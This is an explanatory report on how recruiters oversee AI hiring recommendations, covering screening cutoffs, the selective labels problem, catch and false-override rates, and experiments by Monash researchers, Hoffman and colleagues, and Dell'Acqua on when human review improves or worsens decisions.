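# Human oversight of accurate AI advice in hiring: how recruiters miss faulty recommendations and what reduces the errors

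## How AI advice enters a hiring decision

In AI-assisted hiring, software finds, scores, ranks, summarises or interviews job applicants, and a person decides whom to reject, advance or hire. That person may be a recruiter, who runs the search, or a hiring manager, who will supervise the new employee; here "recruiter" means either. A recommendation, or advice, is anything the system gives the recruiter about an applicant, such as a score out of ten, a place in a ranking, a summary or a proposed rejection. An override is a decision that departs from the recommendation. Employers count on overrides to correct the system's errors.

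Estimates of how many employers use AI in hiring differ widely, mostly because they count different things. SHRM, the American association for human resources (HR) professionals, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 and found AI in 39% of HR departments. Recruiting was the most common use, at 27% of organisations. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used AI somewhere in HR. Resume Genius, a company that sells CV-writing software, asked hiring managers about their own habits and found that nearly 80% use AI in recruitment, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*. *Humanless Resources?*, a July 2026 investigation by the campaign group Privacy International, repeats an estimate of 90% of employers, but that figure covers any automated means of ranking or filtering applicants, which would include simple fixed rules. SHRM's survey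 is a better guide to the use of AI specifically.

Rising application numbers push employers to adopt AI. *The application explosion* (Tyler, 2026) reports from the annual survey of the Institute of Student Employers (ISE) that British employers received an average of 140 applications per graduate vacancy in 2025, up 14% in a year. Two decades earlier the average was 38. In the United States, *The job application got faster. The job search got worse* (Walker, 2026) cites data from the recruiting-software firm Ashby showing about 291 applications per hire, up from roughly 100 in early 2021. Applicants now use AI to write and send applications, which adds to the number that employers use AI to sort.

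### One vacancy, from search to offer

In an illustration from the trade site Chief Talent Officer, an AI tool ranks 600 applicants for a vacancy, flags 450 as weak matches and removes them from the manager's queue. The manager reviews the other 150, interviews eight and makes one offer. Six hundred applicants is a fairly ordinary number. In IT Brew's *How to ensure AI tools aren’t filtering out good IT candidates*, a recruiter at the cybersecurity company Huntress says each role there draws between 600 and more than 2,000 applications.

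AI can enter a hiring decision before anyone applies. LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant searches the site for suitable people, and PeopleGPT, from the startup Juicebox, does the same across the web, according to Hindustan Times' *Job applicants are winning the AI arms race against recruiters*. The recruiter sees a list of names that doesn't show whom the search missed. To find out whom they were missing, staff at the consultancy West Monroe compared an AI sourcing tool's picks with their own manual picks for six months, IT Brew reports. The tool had left out people the staff preferred, and they worked with the vendor to adjust it.

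Applicants then answer eligibility questions. *Key findings*, from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes yes-or-no "kill questions", such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the country. These questions apply a fixed rule and involve no judgement of the person.

Next, the software scores the applicant. Privacy International tried out two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in early 2026. Both showed the recruiter a match score (a percentage on Manatal, a mark out of ten on Talenteria) beside a short written summary. Talenteria gave one applicant 7 out of 10, although its summary listed under three years of relevant legal experience, short of a seven-year threshold. Neither platform showed how it had worked out the score from the CV.

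Some employers score applicants on a test instead of their CV. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied about 4 million applications processed by the vendor pymetrics between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games that measure traits such as processing speed and appetite for risk. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model then scored each new applicant between 0 and 1. Depending on the client, the recruiter saw "recommend" or "do not recommend", a red, yellow or green label, or one of five tiers.

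Interviews may also be partly automated. Talenteria's AI interviewer asks questions by video and generates follow-ups, then gives the recruiter the recording, a transcript, a score for each answer, an average score and a summary. In a simpler format, applicants record answers to fixed questions and software scores the transcripts. This format leads some applicants to drop out before their answers are scored. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment run from Monash University in which 40% of applicants invited to a recorded interview completed it, compared with 68% of those invited to a live online interview. In a control group that only had to confirm its interest, 85% did so.

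Humans still run the final stages of hiring almost everywhere. ISE's *How are employers using AI in early careers recruitment?* (2025) reports that in-person interviews, group tasks, role play and case studies are run entirely by humans in 94 to 100% of cases. But the candidates who reach these stages have already passed every earlier filter.

### How a cutoff turns advice into removal

A recruiter who receives a ranking of all 600 applicants can open any file and disagree, but adding a cutoff turns the same scores into rejections. Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026) describes a trial in which testers set cutoffs by entering just two numbers, 6 and 9, on Talenteria's "Screening Rules" page. Applicants with scores up to 6 were to go to a reject folder, those with scores from 6 to 9 to interview, and those with higher scores to an offer pile. An applicant with a score of 5.8 would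 be a borderline case in a ranked list, but would be rejected under this rule. The feature also applied the rule inconsistently in the trial. Two test applicants with a score of 2.83 went to the reject folder, while others with the same score did not.

The catch rate is the share of faulty recommendations that the recruiter overrides. Suppose the tool errs on 60 of the 600 applicants, placing 40 suitable people below the cutoff and 20 unsuitable people above it. Even if the recruiter spots all 20 errors in the queue, the catch rate is only one third. Reviewing the queue more carefully cannot raise it, because the other 40 errors are among the 450 files that the recruiter does not open.

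Employers often end up with this arrangement without deciding on it. Chief Talent Officer describes how this usually happens. A tool starts by summarising CVs and then begins to rank them. Someone sets a cutoff because the volume is overwhelming, and later the cutoff starts to trigger rejection emails.

A cutoff can also exist only in the recruiter's habits. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager who has each applicant's answers and a red, amber or green score. The manager is trained to review everyone, but in practice studies the greens, looks at some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. Most employers told the regulator that their tools merely supported decisions, but the evidence it saw indicated that the tools were making them, a difference with legal consequences. This is a reason to distrust surveys in which employers describe their own oversight,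 such as Resume Genius's, in which only 6% of hiring managers said that AI could advance or reject people with limited human review.

A low score is more likely to rule an applicant out when a position draws more applications. Pymetrics positions drew 2,404 applications on average, and the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. Bommasani and colleagues treat those as rejections, reasoning that nobody could read so many files by hand, but they did not observe the employers' final decisions. They note that in earlier research with fewer applications, recruiters shortlisted between 18% and 31% of the people an algorithm had ranked in the bottom half.

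### What counts as faulty advice

Advice is faulty when it is wrong for the particular applicant and sound when it is right, judged by the stated criteria or the best available measure of suitability.

Applicants worry most that the software will reject someone suitable. Privacy International's testers set up a screening question on Talenteria that asked which coding languages the applicant knew, and entered "Java, C++, C#, Python, Javascript" as the expected answer. Their test applicant listed Rust, JS, C++, Python and SQL. The software gave one star out of four and the label "No match", citing the missing Java and C#. A technical recruiter would probably have kept that applicant in. Talenteria replied that such questions are meant for strict requirements like a work permit, but Privacy International found no such guidance on the setup page.

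The opposite error is to advance someone unsuitable. The testers had ChatGPT write CVs from the job advert and submitted them uncorrected. One still had the placeholder "[Degree, subject, institution – if applicable]" in place of a qualification. The ChatGPT CVs scored higher than the human-written ones on both platforms. This showed that repeating the advert's wording can raise a CV's score even when the CV contains less information. An unqualified applicant can do the same, although the test did not advance one, since both CVs in each pair were for the same real person.

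Scores may also differ for the same CV. On Talenteria, ten copies of one CV for a legal post scored between 5.5 and 7.23. With the cutoff at 6, the same CV could be rejected or sent to interview. On Manatal, one ChatGPT-written CV scored both 55% and 78%. Identical scripted answers in the AI interview scored from 4.9 to 6.0. People checking a system can detect this kind of fault without knowing how good the applicant is, because if the same file leads to both a rejection and an interview, one of the two recommendations must be wrong.

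These were small tests on free trial accounts, and Talenteria has since moved to a newer model and lets recruiters replace the score with their own. Manatal did not respond, but Talenteria (2026) accepted that scores may vary and added that qualified human reviewers also weigh the same CV differently. Human reviewers do differ. When four professional recruiters independently rated the same 100 interviews in the Monash experiment, their scores correlated at 0.66, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Not all tools have this problem, as the pymetrics models return the same score whenever they process the same game results.

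A system can also put a whole group at a systematic disadvantage, a fault that may be invisible in any single file.

### Why nobody sees the wrongful rejections

All of this assumes that someone can tell a right recommendation from a wrong one, which is hard in hiring because an employer learns how well people do the job only by employing them. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) describes the general form, in which the true outcome is visible only for the people the decision-maker accepted. Let Y = 1 if an applicant would do the job well and A = 1 if the employer hires that applicant. For our vacancy with 600 applicants, the employer observes Y only for the one person hired. Personnel records give Pr(Y = 1 | A = 1), the share of hires who do the job well. The rate of wrongful rejection depends on Pr(Y = 1 | A = 0), the share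 of rejected applicants who would have done the job well, and the employer has no records of that.

An employer that hires an unsuitable person on a tool's advice will notice within months. If the tool rejects a suitable person, the employer never sees that person work and, content with whoever it hired, has no reason to doubt the tool. Recruiters seem aware of this risk. In a survey by the hiring platform Greenhouse that Walker cites, only 21% were "very confident" that their systems were not screening out qualified people. The rejected person's success at another firm might expose the mistake, but firms that use the same vendor may make the same mistake. Among pymetrics applicants who applied to ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation for all ten, more than independent decisions would produce. The data don't show whether those people were suitable.

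Developers and employers therefore use stand-ins for Y, such as clicks, callbacks and past hires, which are plentiful. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, warn that these data don't separate whether a recruiter ever saw the person, whether the two sides liked each other, and whether the person was qualified. They also caution against treating human agreement as the truth. For example, after West Monroe adjusted its sourcing tool, the tool matched the firm's reviewers more closely, which is an improvement only where the reviewers were right.

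### What the Monash experiment found

Avery and colleagues partly worked around the missing feedback. They advertised three real technology jobs in the United States and received 3,296 applications. A widely used commercial AI tool and experienced recruiters independently assessed 1,019 people who completed a recorded interview, using the same scoring guide. The AI tool processed only the transcript, while the recruiters watched or listened to the interview and did not know about the AI. About a year later, the researchers looked the applicants up on LinkedIn and found around 80% of them. They did this regardless of applicants' scores, so they could see outcomes for low scorers too.

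The AI score predicted those outcomes better than the recruiters' score did. An applicant one standard deviation higher on the AI score was 7.2 percentage points more likely to have a new job or role, compared with 3.9 points for the recruiters' score. The recruiters' score added almost nothing to the prediction once the AI score was known. With both scores in the same model, the AI score's effect fell only slightly, to 6.8 points, while the recruiters' fell to 0.9, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

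The way the recruiters scored applicants may partly explain this. Their marks for later answers correlated above 0.80 with their mark for the first, compared with about 0.5 for the AI, which suggests that the recruiters' early impressions carried through the interview. Nearly half of their scores also fell between 3 and 4 on a five-point scale, which left little to separate applicants.

The AI score explained only about 2% of the variation in who found a new job, and its advantage over recruiters on that outcome was statistically significant only at the looser 10% level. Finding a job somewhere is also not the same as performing well in this one. Still, the recruiters were experienced professionals, and they did worse than the AI. This is compatible with Privacy International's results, which concern the consistency of other products' scores, because a score can vary between submissions and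 still rank a thousand applicants better than people do.

### Following too much and too little

A recruiter can therefore make two kinds of error. Overreliance is following faulty advice, such as accepting "No match" for the developer who knows C++ and Rust and so losing a good applicant. Underreliance is overriding sound advice. For example, a recruiter might see a high and well-founded AI interview score but reject the applicant because of a disliked first answer, despite four strong answers after it. The Monash experiment did not measure overrides, because its recruiters never saw the AI scores, but it gives reason to expect that some overrides would make decisions worse.

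Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. A hiring manager who glances at the applicants scored red and rejects them is showing automation bias. The term describes how someone reaches a decision, whereas overreliance describes a decision that turned out wrong. If every red score were deserved, the manager would have made no error but would be no better prepared to catch an undeserved one.

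## What average accuracy hides, and when a human reviewer helps

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a set of similar jobs, and 100 of them are suitable. An AI system advances 80 of the suitable applicants and 30 unsuitable ones, and rejects everyone else.

| | Suitable | Unsuitable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances | 80 | 30 | 110 |
| AI rejects | 20 | 870 | 890 |

The system is right about 950 of the 1,000 applicants, so it is 95% accurate, but it rejects a fifth of the suitable ones. Its accuracy is still high because only 100 applicants are suitable, so even a system that rejected everyone would be 90% accurate.

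More than a quarter of the 110 recommendations to advance are wrong, so a recruiter who interviews those people will soon meet an unsuitable one. Only 20 of the 890 rejections are wrong, or about one in 45. If a recruiter reads 40 rejected files picked at random, there is roughly a 40% chance that none of them was wrongly rejected. Reading all 890 at five minutes each would take about 74 hours, or nearly four hours for each wrongly rejected person found, even if the recruiter recognised all 20.

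### When overrides improve on the AI

Let p be the AI's accuracy, the share of its recommendations that are sound. Let c be the catch rate, and let f be the false override rate, which is the share of sound recommendations that the recruiter overrides. In a yes-or-no decision, the outcome is right if the recruiter follows sound advice or overrides faulty advice. Team accuracy, the share of final decisions that are right when recruiter and AI work together, is therefore:

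team accuracy = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)c

The AI alone scores p. Subtracting p from the team's score leaves (1 − p)c − pf, which is the errors the recruiter fixes minus the errors the recruiter introduces. The recruiter improves on the AI only if this is positive, which means:

c/f > p/(1 − p)

The right-hand side is the number of sound recommendations for every faulty one. It is 3 when the AI is 75% accurate, 5.7 at 85% and 19 at 95%. At 95%, the recruiter must be more than 19 times as likely to override a faulty recommendation as a sound one. In other words, more than half of the recruiter's overrides must be right.

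If an AI is 85% accurate and a recruiter catches 40% of its errors, then 150 of every 1,000 recommendations are faulty and the recruiter fixes 60 of them. If the recruiter also overrides 10% of the sound recommendations, 85 correct decisions become wrong, and the team's accuracy is 82.5%, lower than the AI's alone. If the recruiter overrides only 5% of them, the team's accuracy is 86.75%. The recruiter catches 60 errors in both cases, so an employer that counted only those catches couldn't tell whether the review had raised or lowered accuracy.

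The margin is much smaller for the system in the opening example. A recruiter who caught 40% of its 50 errors would fix 20, but would cancel that gain by overriding 20 of the 950 correct recommendations, or 2.1%. In the formula, c is also independent of p, but Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters suggests that people check less carefully when the AI is better.

### Better judgement or more suspicion

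A recruiter can raise the catch rate by getting better at telling faulty advice from sound, or just by becoming more suspicious of all advice. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, distinguishes these two causes. In this theory, every recommendation leaves the recruiter with some doubt, and the recruiter overrides it when that doubt passes a threshold. Faulty advice produces more doubt on average, but some sound advice produces more doubt than some faulty advice. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average doubt for faulty and for sound advice, in standard deviations. If doubt follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds, then d′ = z(c) − z(f), where c is the catch rate, f is the rate at which the recruiter overrides sound advice, and z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve.

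The recruiter with c = 40% and f = 10% has a d′ of about 1.03. If a manager tells this recruiter to be more sceptical, and the threshold drops until f reaches 20%, the catch rate rises to 57%, but team accuracy with the 85% accurate AI falls from 82.5% to 76.6%. Team accuracy would be highest, at 85.6%, if the recruiter became less suspicious, with a catch rate of only 12% and a false override rate of 1.4%. Reaching c = 40% and f = 5% would take a d′ of about 1.39. Changing the threshold doesn't change d′, so the recruiter would need better information about the applicant or about where the system goes wrong.

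*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) makes the same separation for people who use automated alerts, measuring how far an alert moves the person's cutoff separately from how well the person and the system together tell cases apart. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) models the effects of misplaced trust. People who trust a weak aid too much can do worse than they would alone, and people who trust a strong aid too little do worse than the aid alone. Small shifts in trust caused significant losses, except where the person and the aid were about equally good.

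### When a wrongful rejection costs more than a wrongful interview

Accuracy counts every error the same. For an employer short of good applicants, losing a suitable person may be far worse than spending an hour interviewing an unsuitable one. Let R be the cost of a wrongful rejection and I the cost of a wrongful interview, and look only at the 890 people the system rejected. Here c and f refer to those rejections alone. Overrides pay if 20 × c × R is greater than 870 × f × I, or:

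c/f > 43.5 × I/R

With equal costs, the recruiter needs a c/f ratio of 43.5, which is hardly realistic. If a wrongful rejection costs ten times as much as a wrongful interview, the ratio drops to 4.35. A recruiter with c = 40% and f = 5% would then move 8 suitable people from the reject pile to interview, along with about 44 unsuitable ones. Accuracy would fall, but the employer would avoid rejections that cost as much as 80 wrongful interviews while adding only about 44, before counting the time spent reading.

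For the 110 people the system advanced, by contrast, catching an error saves one interview, while a false override loses a suitable applicant. If the two errors are equally bad, the recruiter needs a ratio of only 2.7 for checking these applicants to be worthwhile, but if wrongful rejection is ten times worse, the required ratio rises to about 27. The recruiter's ratio is 8, so they should check the advanced applicants in the first case and the rejected ones in the second. Employers usually check the advanced applicants in either case, because those are the files in front of them. Selective review, which sends only chosen cases to a person, is one way to change that.

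### How to measure reliance

Measuring c and f requires cases with known answers, so that researchers can see what recruiters do when the advice is right and when it is wrong. Asking recruiters whether they trust the system won't reveal either rate. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, distinguish overreliance, a behavior, from trust, an attitude, since a person may also follow advice to save time. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compares how often people follow correct suggestions with how often they follow incorrect ones, and the difference between those rates is c − f.

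*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) records whether the person's first judgement, the AI's advice and the final decision were each right, which gives eight possible patterns for each case. By a common standard, people rely on AI appropriately if they accept correct advice more often than they refuse it when their first judgement was wrong, and refuse incorrect advice more often than they accept it when their first judgement was right. The paper proves that meeting this standard doesn't by itself make the team better than both the person and the AI alone. If the AI is the more accurate of the two and the person never departs from a judgement they share, the team does better than both if, and only if, the AI is usually wrong when the person overrules it, which is the break-even condition again.

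They applied the framework to seven medical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The published counts are detailed enough to calculate c and f for each study.

| Task | AI alone | Team | c | f | c/f | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat patterns (ECG) | 70% | 66% | 29% | 17% | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Bleeding risk (colonoscopy) | 83% | 78% | 49% | 16% | 3.0 | 5.0 |
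| Knee lesions (MRI) | 80% | 77% | 66% | 20% | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Small-bowel lesions | 81% | 80% | 39% | 10% | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 80% | 84% | 63% | 10% | 6.1 | 4.0 |
| Colorectal lesions | 73% | 80% | 42% | 5.5% | 7.6 | 2.7 |
| Spinal fractures (X-ray) | 78% | 88% | 86% | 11% | 7.7 | 3.5 |

The radiologists reading knee scans caught two thirds of the AI's errors, compared with 42% for the endoscopists judging colorectal lesions. But the radiologists also rejected a fifth of the AI's sound advice, so they made its results worse, while the endoscopists improved them. Subtracting the share of sound advice rejected (f) from the share of errors caught (c) would have wrongly ranked the radiologists higher, at 46 points to the endoscopists' 36.

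Campagner and colleagues describe the four failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. The AI was more accurate than the clinicians in all four, but the knee study fits this explanation badly because its radiologists intervened a lot and were often wrong when they did. The AI was simulated in five of the seven studies, including all four failures, so its errors may not have resembled those of a real product.

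### Experiments on people working with AI

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports differences in standard deviations, as Hedges' g, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

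That average covers two opposite results. When people were better than the AI at the task, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Results also varied by type of task, with a loss of 0.27 when people chose among fixed options, as a recruiter does with an applicant, and a gain of 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. That gain alone was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

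Two experiments in the collection show the difference, because the AI was 73% accurate in both. In the first, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI alone. In the second, people classified pictures of birds. They scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, 17 points above the AI alone. Since the AI was wrong 27% of the time, they must have overridden at least 63% of its wrong answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. If so, recruiters may be poor at judging when to override the AI, since in the Monash study it predicted applicants' later job outcomes better than experienced recruiters did.

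*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 were an exception in these data, showing no overall effect in either direction. A later replication suggests that the problem persists, although those results could have meant it was fading as systems and study designs improved. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and code studies of generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier set. Across 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, the combination scored 0.35 below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. The direction of the finding is more dependable than its exact size, because the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work themselves and results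 varied a great deal between studies.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, offer a more hopeful reading of the original 74 papers. Only 10 of them included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case, and people generally need to find out when a system was wrong to learn when to trust it. With such feedback, people working with AI showed an average gain of 0.12 over the better of the person or the AI alone. Without it, they showed an average loss of 0.17. Neither average was clearly different from zero, and no study had varied feedback experimentally, so the evidence is tentative. It also offers little help in hiring, where no such feedback exists for rejected applicants.

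Several experiments trace the loss to people giving good systems too little weight. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, which draws on a 2025 review by Rieger, Onnasch, Roesler and Manzey, offers three explanations: people want to contribute, they underestimate the system even after seeing its accuracy figures, and they prefer human judgement to a machine's. Its examples come from medical diagnosis, baggage screening and face matching, but the first explanation would apply fairly strongly to a recruiter whose job is to oversee the tool, because agreeing with it all day can feel like not doing the job.

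*Leaving money on the table* (2025) tested whether people rely more on an aid as it improves. In a detection task with 127 participants, reliance didn't increase enough to match the better aid, and performance fell furthest below the achievable level when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. In *The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome quality*, Starke and Baber gave 36 people a fraud detection task and told some of them how reliable their system was. Only those told that it was 100% reliable followed it systematically. When the figure is lower, people seem to look for the errors themselves, and with a very accurate system most of the errors they think they find will be false alarms.

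### Managers who overrode a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) provides the best evidence on overrides in real hiring. It studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call centre work. An algorithm turned applicants' answers about skills, personality and job situations into a green, yellow or red score, based on which answers had predicted good performance in the past. Managers saw the score but could hire whomever they chose. The data cover about 400,000 applicants and 91,000 hires by 445 managers after the firms introduced the test.

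Workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer, which matters because the median worker in this job leaves after 99 days and spends several of the first weeks in paid training. The researchers then counted exceptions, cases in which a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one went unhired. They divided this count by the maximum possible for that applicant pool. The resulting rate averaged 22% and varied widely between managers.

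Managers who made more exceptions ended up with worse workers, which suggests that they weren't acting on useful information missing from the test. An exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with job tenures 6 to 7% shorter, even among managers at the same location choosing from similar pools. Hoffman and colleagues also compared applicants whom a manager had passed over and hired in a later month with those hired ahead of them. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed about 12% longer than the reds. For greens passed over in favour of yellows, the difference was only 4%, and the estimate was too imprecise to rely on.

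At six of the firms the researchers could measure output per hour, and managers who made more exceptions got no noticeable gain in it, so they don't seem to have been trading length of stay for productivity. A more serious weakness is that the data don't include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases in which a green applicant turned the job down. The pattern held, however, in pools with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, where this is less likely. The study shows that these managers' overrides were poor on the whole, but it can't show what a ban on overrides would do, because managers weren't randomly assigned to make more or fewer exceptions.

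### Information that only the recruiter has

Defenders of human review reply that a system's measured accuracy reflects only the data it received. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema tonight, used by someone who knows that he has just broken his leg. Recruiters can have similar knowledge. A hiring manager might mention on the phone that the team has switched from Java to Rust, while the system is still scoring applicants against the old advert. A recruiter who overrides those scores is using information the system lacked, and testing the system on past data could not have shown the value of that information.

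The reply holds when the information is missing from the system's inputs, predicts job performance, and leads the recruiter to override the AI only for the applicants it concerns. The Monash recruiters had extra information, since they could see and hear applicants whom the AI assessed only from a transcript, but their scores added almost nothing to its predictions. People also see exceptions where there are none, which is why the radiologists overruled so much sound advice.

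The type of job also matters. Hoffman and colleagues limit their finding to simple, individual work, and expect a manager's own impressions to be worth more where the work is skilled and complex. The HR managers in their study generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to discover their mistakes. A hiring manager choosing an engineer for their own team is better placed both to judge the candidates and to find out later if the choice was wrong.

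Measured accuracy can also fail to hold for the vacancy at hand if the vendor tested the system on different jobs or applicants. The recruiter with c = 40% and f = 5% would lower accuracy to about 92% if the system really is 95% accurate for this employer's applicants, but would raise it to about 81% if the system is only 75% accurate for them. Without outcomes for rejected applicants, the employer may not know which accuracy figure applies.

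## Why checking weakens as the AI improves

The break-even ratio leaves out the effort of checking. After fifty recommendations that all looked right, spending five minutes on the fifty-first file seems like a waste. In the 2022 working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua modeled this intuition mathematically and then tested it on professional recruiters.

### When checking is worth the effort

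In the model, an applicant is either suitable or unsuitable, and the AI gives the recruiter a score s between 0 and 1. Scores have density a·s^(a−1) for suitable applicants and a·(1 − s)^(a−1) for unsuitable ones, where a is the AI's precision. If a = 1, every score is equally likely for both groups, so the AI is useless. As a increases, suitable applicants tend to score closer to 1 and unsuitable ones closer to 0.

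The recruiter uses the score to work out the probability that this applicant is suitable, called the posterior. If half of all applicants are suitable, Bayes' rule gives:

posterior = s^(a−1) / [s^(a−1) + (1 − s)^(a−1)]

The recruiter can now follow the AI or check the file, which reduces the payoff by C. A right decision is worth 1, and in the model a check always reveals the truth, so checking is worth 1 − C. Following advice to hire is worth the posterior probability that the applicant is suitable, and following advice to reject is worth 1 minus that posterior. The recruiter therefore checks only when the posterior lies between C and 1 − C. With C = 0.2, the recruiter checks every applicant whose chance of being suitable is between 20% and 80% and follows the AI on the rest.

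A more precise AI pushes posteriors towards 0 and 1, which leaves fewer applicants in the range worth checking. With even odds and C = 0.2, the model gives these results for three AIs:

| Precision a | AI alone | Files checked | Faulty advice caught | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 60% | 84% | 96.0% |
| 2.5 | 82% | 39% | 76% | 95.7% |
| 4 | 94% | 12% | 64% | 97.8% |

Between the first two rows, the AI improves by seven points, but the team gets slightly worse. All of the team's errors come from advice that the recruiter follows without checking. That advice is right more often in the second row, 93% of the time instead of 90%, but there is 50% more of it.

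Team accuracy dips only slightly, to a low of about 95.6% when the AI is about 80% accurate, and then rises as the AI improves further. The dip disappears once the time spent checking is counted against accuracy. The recruiter's net payoff is 0.84 with the weakest of the three AIs, 0.88 with the second and 0.95 with the strongest. It is therefore sensible for the recruiter to check less as the AI improves, and only an employer who counts accuracy but ignores checking time would see a loss.

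The model assumes that a check always finds the truth, which implies that a useless AI would be ideal for accuracy, because the recruiter would check every file and never be wrong. If a check is right only 90% of the time, the recruiter checks only when the posterior is between 30% and 70%. Team accuracy with the three AIs is then 87.0%, 89.6% and 95.9%, so each upgrade helps. Accuracy still dips among weaker AIs, from 90% with a useless AI to about 86% with one that is 69% accurate. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that imperfect checks would turn the U-shaped curve into a J and argues that the tension survives. It does, but whether a particular upgrade lowers accuracy then depends on how good the recruiter's checks are. The recruiters in his experiment were right only 72% of the time on their own, and if a check can do no better than that, the model's recruiter should hardly check at all.

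A second theorem in the paper, that people who underrate the AI make better decisions, depends on the same assumption. Dell'Acqua notes that this assumption rules out cases in which the AI is more accurate than the person. The Monash experiment found such a case in hiring.

### What it costs to keep people alert

An employer might pay recruiters to keep checking the AI's advice. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable. Suppose an employer pays a bonus for every correct final decision, and a check finds any error but takes effort the recruiter values at $1. Because the check changes the outcome only when the AI is wrong, the bonus must be at least $4 per decision to make checking worthwhile if the AI errs on a quarter of files, $20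 if it errs on 5%, and $100 if it errs on 1%.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the payment needed to keep people checking rises without limit as the AI's errors become rare. If the employer pays a fixed amount for each correct decision, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1 divided by the AI's error rate, even if the employer pays only on a random sample of checked files. A more complicated rule, such as a bonus for a high overall score, might slow the growth but can't stop it. Their solution is to plant known errors among the files, so that the reward for checking no longer depends on the AI's error rate. The proofs assume that people weigh only money against effort. Recruiters with some professional pride will check more than the proofs predict, but employers can't easily plan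 around that.

### The experiment with 181 recruiters

Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters from an online freelance platform at their own rates, which averaged about $40 an hour, and offered each a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an OECD survey that tested real adults' maths skills, so he knew the right answer for every application, including those the recruiters rejected. Real hiring data almost never include that information for rejected applicants.

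He randomly assigned the recruiters to work with no AI, an AI that was 75% accurate, one that was 85% accurate, or a perfect one. The 85% AI was the best that about 400 software engineers had produced for an earlier study. He told recruiters in the instructions how accurate their AI was. They practised on four files alone and eight with the AI, learning after each whether they had been right. The main results come from the remaining 32 files, on which recruiters got no feedback, and include only the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check.

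| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters' accuracy | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Advice followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

The weaker AI added 3.1 points to the recruiters' unaided accuracy, and the stronger one added 2.1. The one-point difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52, where researchers usually look for 0.05 or less), so the experiment did not show that the better AI made recruiters' interview decisions worse. But the recruiters were no more accurate with the stronger AI, even though it was ten points more accurate than the weaker one.

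The paper's main finding comes from a second measure, a ten-point scale that combines each decision with the recruiter's stated confidence in it. Unaided recruiters averaged 7.08. The 75% AI raised this by 0.29 and the 85% AI by 0.08. The difference between the two had a p-value of 0.06, or 0.05 after further statistical controls. Dell'Acqua says he registered both measures in advance. But recruiters can score higher on this scale by being more confident in their correct decisions, without changing any decisions.

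The effect on time is much clearer. Recruiters with the weaker AI spent ten seconds (50%) longer on each application than those with no AI. Recruiters with the 85% AI took about as long as those with no AI, so "falling asleep" isn't quite the right description. The extra time with the weaker AI didn't go into opening more of the application, since recruiters in every group clicked on about the same number of sections.

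The $20 bonus gave the recruiters little financial reason to check. If it rose evenly with the number of correct decisions, each correct decision was worth about 62 cents. A check that always found the right answer would then have earned an average of 9 cents with the 85% accurate AI and 16 cents with the 75% accurate AI. At $40 an hour, those amounts pay for about 8 and 14 seconds of work.

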